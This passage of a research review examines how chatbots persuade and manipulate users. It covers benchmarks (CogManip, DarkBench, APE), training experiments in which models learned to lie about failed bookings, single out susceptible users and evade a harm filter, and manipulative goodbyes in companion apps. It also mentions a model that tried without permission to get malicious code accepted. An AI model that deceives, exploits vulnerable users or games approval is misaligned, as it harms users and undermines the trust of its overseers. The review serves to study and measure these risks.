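Models also make wrong inferences. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how stereotypes affect a model's picture of its user. In one test, users stated their age group when they introduced themselves. A probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal state, recovered the right group 100% of the time just after the introduction, but only 66.6% of the time at the end of the conversation, six rounds later.

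*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies a chatbot that adapts its persuasion to signals from users' bodies without telling them.

A model that is better at inferring people's traits is not necessarily more persuasive. In the Reddit experiment, models that received guesses about a poster's traits were about as persuasive as models that saw only the post. Inferences can still harm people if they let a company single out those who are lonely or in debt, or if they reveal something a person wanted to keep private.

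### Why control over personal data is not enough

Many privacy protections assume that people know when they are giving out information. A customer can leave her date of birth blank on a form, refuse to share her purchase history or ask a company to delete it. She can't refuse in the same way when a chatbot estimates her age from a remark about her granddaughter starting university. She may not know about the estimate, in which case she can't correct it if it's wrong. Deleting the estimate would achieve little if the company kept the conversation, because the model could estimate her age again.

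*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of privacy in AI agents with lasting memory, shows how much stricter a filter has to be to catch indirect clues. The study used language models to check users' messages for 24 personal attributes. One check looked for facts the user had stated, and the other for attributes a careful reader could narrow down from the message and the conversation before it. The strict filter rejected any message that failed either check. A filter that looked only for stated ages would pass the remark about the granddaughter, while the strict one should stop it. But a customer who followed the strict rule could hardly discuss her heating, since the size of her house and the hours she spends in it are clues too.

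It may be more practical to restrict what a chatbot does with its inferences. An energy supplier could let its chatbot use signs of illness or money trouble to offer help with bills, but not to sell a tariff. The supplier would then have to check the chatbot's behaviour, because a list of the collected data would not show what the chatbot had inferred.

### Chatbots that remember

Some assistants store information about their users between conversations, so they can build up a profile without anyone filling in a form. In principle, an assistant with memory could also learn which arguments have worked on a particular person. This is different from having that person's age or politics, and an experiment with one short conversation can't test it.

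*MERIT* (2026) describes a system of this kind for selling insurance. It talks to each customer once a year and can draw on records from earlier years, including a summary of each conversation, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is and a log of the haggling over price. The log lists the opening price, the discounts the customer asked for, the agent's offers and the outcome, and a language model adds notes on which concessions worked. The system also retrieves the eight pieces of advice from past experience that best match the current situation. A customer who gave in after a small discount last year might therefore get the same discount this year, even if the insurer could afford a bigger one.

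However, the customers in *MERIT* are personas, not real people. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses people's histories to predict what will persuade them, but it does not show that a chatbot with those histories would succeed. Few experiments, if any, seem to have tested a persuasive chatbot on real people with and without a memory of their earlier conversations. Whether memory makes chatbots more persuasive is therefore an open question, and the small effects of giving a chatbot a profile do not settle it.

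Memory might also make an assistant more persuasive by making users feel that it knows them. They could trust it more and tell it more, which would give it more to remember. But trust doesn't always lead to influence. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated.

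Researchers could test whether memory makes an assistant more persuasive by letting people use one for some weeks and then having it argue for something they had never discussed with it. For this conversation, the assistant would have its full memory with one randomly assigned group, no memory with a second, and only trivial memories with a third, such as the user's name and the last recipe they asked for. If the third group changed their views as much as the first, the feeling of being known would probably matter more than the facts the assistant had about them.

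## Tests on models without human participants

Researchers can't ethically let a chatbot try to talk a volunteer into violence, or train a chatbot to encourage a real person's addiction. But they can replace the person with another language model that plays the user, as Akbulut and colleagues did for their most aggressive instructions. Such tests are also cheap and easy to repeat.

Some of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that researchers can run on any model. Others are training experiments, in which researchers reward a model for something and see what it learns to do.

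### CogManip, from scenario to score

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 models in conversations where they had a reason to manipulate someone. The test has four steps:

1. **Scenarios.** Gemini 3.1 Pro generated scenarios from a few handwritten examples, and the researchers screened them to get 1,000. They cover emotional support, unclear rules, public issues, shopping and life plans. In one, someone close to retirement who can't afford any losses asks whether to choose safe deposits or riskier products that may pay more.
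2. **Conversation.** GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. The model under test receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before each reply it writes private notes on its strategy, which the simulated user can't see.
3. **Manipulation score.** GPT-4o also acts as the judge. It reads the replies and the private notes, then gives a score from 0 to 10 for each of 15 strategies, such as flattery, false urgency and inventing facts. The highest possible total is 150.
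4. **Resistance score.** The judge rates from 0 to 1 how well the simulated user kept its own judgement.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 is about as capable as those four but was among the lower scorers, so capable models don't always score high. The judge found no cases of a model flatly denying something the user had experienced or defending an error after the user had pointed it out.

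### Manipulation or obedience?

Every model in the main test had instructions to pursue a hidden goal and never mention it. One of the 15 strategies, "strategic sandbagging", means having a goal in the private notes while appearing neutral in the reply. A model that followed its instructions would score points for this almost automatically, and sandbagging was one of the three most common strategies. A high total score therefore partly reflects obedience to the operator.

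The judge's instructions also push scores up. They tell the judge to identify as many strategies as possible and not to give a zero lightly. Even one unnecessary expression of sympathy counts if the model planned it.

The resistance score has a similar problem. Yue and colleagues report that simulated users resisted less when models manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89. But the simulated users had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targeted their weaknesses, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how real people would react.

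People also scored 1,680 of the conversations. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person scored, the correlation between human scores and the judge's was 0.46. The judge's scores evidently reflected some of what people saw, but not reliably enough to support fine distinctions between models.

A further experiment is more informative because it varied the instructions given to the same model. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.4 points out of ten and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.0. An instruction that pressed it to steer the user raised these scores by 0.7 and 0.4. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

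### DarkBench

A dark pattern is a design that steers people against their own intentions, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour in chatbots. They sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models check all the replies for six dark patterns.

| Pattern | What the chatbot does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
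| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | Tries to make the user feel that they are friends | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces misinformation, criminal advice or similar content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presents itself as a person or as having feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favours its developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforces the user's views | 13% |

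The overall average was 48%, and the averages for individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke these patterns, so the overall average isn't an estimate of how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary conversations. Harmful generation may not belong on the list, since a chatbot that writes a fake news story on request isn't manipulating the person who asked for it, but leaving it out would only lower the average to about 47%.

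The scores are now mainly of historical interest. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the system prompts that companies use in their products. Attempts to keep users talking also occur in real companion apps, but DarkBench can't measure how often.

Kran and colleagues used judges from three companies to limit bias in the ratings, but still found signs of it. The Gemini judge rated Gemini models lower for brand bias than the GPT and Claude judges did.

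### Will a model even try?

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model would attempt to persuade, rather than whether it succeeded. Its test, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) from the research organisation FAR.AI, has 600 statements, including harmless opinions, conspiracy theories, arguments for removing human control over AI, and calls for torture or mass murder. The system prompt tells the model to persuade a simulated user who rejects the statement, and a judge decides whether each reply is an attempt. Whether the simulated user changes its mind doesn't affect the score, so it matters less how realistic that user is.

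GPT-4o tried to persuade users of 59 of the 100 most harmful statements. When Kowal and colleagues asked it directly to help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help with a massacre, but not requests to persuade someone else to commit one. The researchers also used OpenAI's paid customisation service to give GPT-4o extra training designed to remove its safeguards. It then attempted persuasion in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of harm.

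The judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample chosen to include difficult cases, and on 77% of the cases in that sample about the most harmful topics. Five models judging the same conversations put GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics between 56% and 65%, so the choice of judge changed the figure but not the conclusion.

Judges were much worse at grading the strength of an attempt. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings were hardly better than guesses. This is another reason to be careful with CogManip, where GPT-4o graded 15 strategies from 0 to 10.

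FAR.AI showed its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that newer versions of their models made far fewer attempts to persuade on harmful topics. The improvement did not last at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found attempt rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% on its low reasoning setting, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. That 90% rate fell to about 25% when the model reasoned for longer, and to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

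These results suggest that developers can largely prevent such attempts, but that a new model may lack the protection an older one had. Regular testing would catch this at little cost. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the test, includes a March 2026 rerun on three older models, which took about 20 minutes per model and cost about $16 in total. The results roughly matched the original ones.

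### Using a customer's troubles against them

A model that promotes an operator's product might have recommended it without being told to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing each model's recommendations with and without an operator's goal. They first asked each model up to 20 times, without a goal, which of two options it would recommend. If its answers clearly favored one, they made the other the operator's goal.

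In one scenario, an airline customer can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentions that money is tight. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it was given no goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher.

The researchers also sent a matching message from a customer who said that money was not an issue. This let them check whether the model exploited hardship in particular, or made use of whatever the customer said. Suppose that adding the goal raises the share of replies that exploit the customer's situation from 2% to 20% when money is tight, and from 1% to 9% when it isn't. The extra exploitation of hardship is

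(20 − 2) − (9 − 1) = 10 percentage points

Across the nine open models in the study, the actual figure was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Of all 15 models, 14 pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies when openly told to, but was less likely to push it on customers with money worries than on those without. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, exploited money worries far more than the open models did, by 21.6 points. As in APE, newer GPT models did better, but a newer Gemini model did not.

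The study also shows that results depend heavily on the judging method. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash whether a sales pitch exploited the customer's situation, the models were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the main results, two models instead checked each reply sentence by sentence, and the researchers kept a label for testing detectors only if both models agreed. These labels matched the human ones 96% of the time on replies where two human annotators agreed. But each conversation had only one message and one reply, and the researchers did not test whether real customers would take the advice.

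### Training a model to win approval

In all these benchmarks except DarkBench, the model had instructions to persuade or to pursue a goal. A training experiment can test whether manipulation appears without such instructions. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that chatbots trained on human approval would have an incentive to win it by any means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on ratings from simulated users.

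They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and used four settings:

- **Therapy:** the user is tempted to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs, and likes being encouraged.
- **Booking:** the user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something risky.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question that reveals their views.

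In each round, the model talked to users played by a language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Before the next round, training made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

Nobody told the model to lie, but customers tend to give a low rating when they hear that a booking has failed and are pleased when they hear that it went through. A customer who wrongly thinks they have a ticket gives the same rating as one who has it. Replies vary by chance, so a few will be vague about the error or claim success. These replies get higher ratings, so training makes them more common, and the next round may produce bolder versions.

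Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in settings where the original model had mostly behaved well. The model lied about bookings or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. It encouraged drug use and theft, didn't mention the risks of things users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. It told one pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from work was a clever plan. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

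Some of this behaviour depended on unrealistic conditions. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk in the advice setting always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour could emerge, not to estimate how common it would be.

### How the model singled out a few users

Most people with a drug problem would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging it. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only a minority of users gave high ratings for encouragement, and the rest preferred sensible advice. They also gave the model a short note about each user, which described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

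Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to treat the other 98% properly, because this earned the highest ratings from both groups.

Selecting extreme ratings may help explain how such a small group had so much influence. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve susceptible users and ten would count as thumbs-up. If all three users gave top ratings, they would supply almost a third of the examples the model learned to imitate.

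In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible, and the researchers changed the clues to which ones they were. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target gullible people, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, users in both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

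The model could pick its targets using any clue that correlated with higher ratings, without needing to understand why those people were vulnerable. This is closer to associative than to causal theory of mind. In real life, few clues would be as reliable as the colours in this experiment, so a model might miss more vulnerable people and target more people who aren't vulnerable.

### How an average hides the harm

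Suppose a company will release a chatbot if no more than 3% of its replies are harmful. The chatbot gives harmful replies to 1% of ordinary users, who make up 98% of the total, and to 80% of the susceptible 2%. Its overall rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 80% = 0.98% + 1.6% ≈ 2.6%

so it passes. If it had a million users, 16,000 of the 20,000 susceptible ones would still get a harmful reply.

The company may not even find the 2.6%. If its test questions contain no clues about the user, the chatbot will answer them all as it would answer an ordinary user and score 1%. Separate results for each group would reveal the problem, but only if the company knew which groups to compare, and it is unlikely to test people who like red as a separate group.

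Similarly, when Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, their trained models often scored about the same as the original. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference from the original.

### Fixes that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried continued safety training as a remedy, mixing ordinary safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. The model remained almost as harmful in the therapy setting, but its scores on the standard tests improved, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

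The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. They tried a simple question about harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which also avoided admitting the error and was harder for the filter to detect. The filter had access to the error, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

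Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning nearly always presented harmful encouragement as good for the user, and sometimes presented deceiving the user the same way. An auditor looking for a stated wish to do harm would rarely have found one.

### Later experiments

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two other small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages, and the model learned from the winning message. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the prompts told the models to be truthful.

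The percentages can sound more alarming than the changes were. For example, a 57% increase in misleading sales pitches was a rise from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches. The experiment is more useful as a check on simulated users, because El and Zou also showed product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. At least some of what worked on simulated customers therefore also worked on people.

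Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's ratings taught models to convince the raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right.

It is less clear how much training on approval contributes to the behaviour of ordinary chatbots. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people are even slightly too inclined to prefer replies that agree with them, training on their preferences can strengthen that bias and make models more sycophantic. The paper proposes a correction that stays as close as possible to the usual training result without letting the model become more sycophantic than it was before. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of fully open models and found that most of it came from stages before preference training, when the models learned from general text and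 example dialogues.

The two findings are compatible, since training on preferences can amplify a habit a model already has. However, both concern agreement with users in general. Few researchers, if any, seem to have tested whether a leading 2026 model would learn to single out the 2% of users who reward it for harmful advice.

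## Evidence from everyday use and long contact

Researchers have to follow people for weeks, or examine products already in use, to study effects such as growing fond of a chatbot or regretting sending a message it wrote. Simulated users can't have these reactions, and a volunteer is unlikely to have them in ten minutes.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most make money from subscriptions, paid extras or adverts, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user wants to leave.

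Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the proportion exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to close it.

The researchers tested six real apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two people checked each reply for emotional manipulation. The paper's abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells", although they came from a simulated user.

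PolyBuzz used a manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

These rates don't show that the companies planned the behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive character may reflect its creator's taste. A model could also have learned such behaviour in training, as the models in the experiments by Williams and colleagues did. Whether a company planned the behaviour matters if laws on companion chatbots make it liable only for what it intended. Adverts alone don't explain the pattern, since Chai carried them and still had the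 lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics.

### Did people stay, and how did they feel?

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies and how people responded to it in the experiment. Some of the apps' replies used more than one tactic.

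| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says that it needs the user and will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
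| Acts as if it can physically stop the user | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The most effective was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to tell the user. According to the paper's summary, manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the absolute increase was small, at about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds.

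Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five tactics, with some writing back to complain. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who reassured a pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

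In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so its effect evidently doesn't depend on a close bond.

The researchers also showed 1,137 people a short exchange and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 when the chatbot said a neutral goodbye, 70 when it begged the user to stay and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. It was 43 when the chatbot used the hint, even though people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. Companies may therefore lose customers over clumsy manipulation but not over the kind that works best. These people were judging a chatbot they had never talked to, so regular users might feel differently.

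Losing 82 seconds hardly matters once, but would add up to more than eight hours a year if it happened every day. Each participant said only one goodbye, so the study didn't test whether the effect lasts, and people might soon learn to ignore the trick.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

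- **Beliefs:** Claude confirms something false or unfounded, for example that a user's colleagues are part of a plot against them.
- **Values:** the user lets Claude make a moral judgement for them, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the user hands over a personal decision or task, such as writing the message that ends a relationship.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those with little relevance to the question, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers then studied summaries of similar conversations.

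The researchers rated the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. A woman who asks Claude whether to leave her husband and accepts its answer may have given up her own judgement, or she may have already made up her mind.

Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

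These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that at the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether such conversations were spread across many users or concentrated among a few.

### Influence that users ask for

When Claude distorted a belief in these conversations, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and few of the conversations resembled a sales pitch. In one group, it used words like "CONFIRMED" in response to people who thought relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. In others, people asked what to text someone they were dating, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

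Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive victims, because they asked for Claude's verdicts and scripts and rarely pushed back. Most definitions of manipulation would therefore exclude these cases. Tarsney's definition might include them, because it depends only on the effect a statement tends to have on people.

Some people appeared to act on what Claude told them. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. People ended relationships, sent angry messages and prepared public announcements. Some who had sent messages written by Claude came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

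Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But their study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have done the same without Claude. For example, someone convinced that a neighbour is spying on them might confront the neighbour anyway.

### What users thought of these conversations

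In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

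A company that trained a chatbot directly on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. But developers usually train on more than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies to select from up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. The selected replies were about as likely as the others to encourage distortion, so this kind of training might neither cause nor cure the problem.

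Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that Claude was having more influence, that people were confiding in it more, or that different people were giving ratings.

The measurements are also rough. Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this is a lenient test, because confusing "moderate" with "severe" counts as agreement. The first filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models, though it published its prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis.

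### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Unlike chat records, a randomised trial can show cause and effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,028 British adults, run by a team that included researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford. Participants talked to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

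The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, this let them adjust the trait by degrees, and users could not easily override it in conversation. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

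In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

People who talked to the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew during the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. It also grew with the cold versions, and the extra growth with the warm ones was small and barely statistically significant. People's sense that the model understood them declined.

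The survey answers of 23% of participants showed attachment growing while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis of addiction. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who had a warm version and discussed personal matters, the estimate was one more for every 11.

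Using a warm version of a language model for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

Enjoyment and attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and were lower with the warmest. On a scale from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, the peak was at 0.5, and the researchers place the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3. Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be close to the level of warmth that people become most attached to.

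Memory had surprisingly little effect on how engaging people found the model or how attached they became, although they clearly noticed whether it remembered them. People also found warm versions without memory more personalised than cold ones. The trial didn't test whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive, but it suggests that a chatbot can make people feel known even when it has little information about them.

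### A belief that changed without an argument

The trial did measure one change in belief. After a month with a warm version, people were more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious and have feelings, by about 5 points out of 100. The researchers had not told the model to argue for this, but a chatbot that says it feels sad, or that it once had a similar experience, implies that it is conscious and has feelings, and users may gradually accept this.

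In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The warm versions had no detectable effect on their beliefs about AI consciousness. Repeated contact may therefore change beliefs that a single conversation doesn't, although the single conversation could have had an effect that faded within the month.

The participants talked to the chatbot because they were in a trial with a fixed schedule. Lonely people who seek out a chatbot when they want company might become more attached to it, or benefit more from it, than these participants.

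### Adverts in chatbots

Adverts give a company another reason to keep people talking to its chatbot. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test adverts in ChatGPT for some adult users in the US. It said the adverts would be clearly labelled and appear below the answers, that they would not influence the answers, and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. The next month, Anthropic said Claude would remain free of adverts.

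In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot promoted sponsored books as part of its advice. If OpenAI keeps its promise, its adverts will instead appear in a labelled box under the answer and won't change the answer itself, so users can ignore them without having to doubt the advice.

Separation doesn't remove every concern, because the subject of a conversation can still determine which advert appears. Someone who has just described a miserable week might see an advert for a holiday, much as Graff's Alice saw one for concert tickets. Even an honest, clearly labelled advert could reach people when they are least likely to stick to their plans.

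Outsiders could partly check the promise by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without adverts and comparing how often the answers favour advertisers. A difference could have other causes, such as a better model on the paid plan, so a more reliable test would need OpenAI to switch adverts on and off at random for otherwise identical accounts. Neither test would show whether the need for advertising revenue had led the company to train a more talkative or agreeable model for everyone.

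### Why some writers doubt that chatbots persuade many people

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. If chatbots are more persuasive than champion debaters, one might expect to see such evidence in elections, sales or public opinion. Tadepalli's main explanation is that an AI can't make people listen, even if it can win a debate.

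Simon agrees that attention is the harder problem, and adds that people are difficult to move once they have formed a view. He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that campaigns would pay $48 to $75 for each voter they persuade with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million to spend would therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The difference could decide a close race, but it is much smaller than the laboratory results might suggest.

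Linch (2026) considers a wider set of skills, including winning attention, building relationships and spreading ideas to a mass audience, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. This rating is lower than the experiments alone would suggest because Linch gives more weight to how little AI influence is visible in the world.

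The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues supports the sceptics. Participants were already using the assistant, so they were paying attention to it, but its covert arguments about basic income had little effect.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon become much more persuasive than the best humans. Linch also suspects that experiments understate how persuasive current models can be, partly because ethical rules stop researchers from letting the models lie freely.

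### Influence that leaves few traces

One reply to the sceptics is that influence in private conversations would be hard to see. Members of r/changemyview argued with language models for months without publicly saying they suspected it. People who have picked up an opinion from a chatbot may remember it as their own, and a person who takes bad advice may never report it, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

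Small effects would also disappear among everything else that changes public opinion. Suppose that 5% of voters discuss an election with a biased chatbot, and that it changes the vote of 2% of them:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1% of all voters

If a chatbot changed the vote of one person in every 1,000, it would change 30,000 votes in an electorate of 30 million. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not detect this, because its margin of error is about three percentage points.

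AISI lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, extremist groups using it to expand recruitment, and propagandists using it to write in many languages. It also describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model, without permission, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI says these examples illustrate the risks but don't show how effective the influence is.

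If chatbots were swaying a tenth of voters in national elections, pollsters and campaigns would probably have noticed, even if the conversations were private. Small effects could go unnoticed, so the lack of visible effects is only weak evidence against them, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

The argument about attention is also much stronger for political campaigns than for companionship and personal advice. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, but the people who asked Claude about their marriages went to it themselves. Chatbots could therefore have considerable influence on some people's private lives even though there is little sign of mass political persuasion.

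### What data would settle it

Researchers know much less about how many people have chatbot conversations that could influence them than about how strong that influence can be. OpenAI, Google and other companies could estimate from their own records how often people discuss elections, investments or medical decisions with their chatbots, and how often the chatbots recommend one side. They could publish these estimates using privacy protections like those in the Claude study.

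Companies could also test a suspected influence by removing it. A companion app could give a random half of its users a plain goodbye for three months, then compare the two halves' time on the app, cancellations, sleep and social lives. If people with the plain goodbye spent less time on the app and were happier, the manipulative replies would be doing cumulative harm. If the halves hardly differed, the extra 82 seconds would probably be a passing annoyance.

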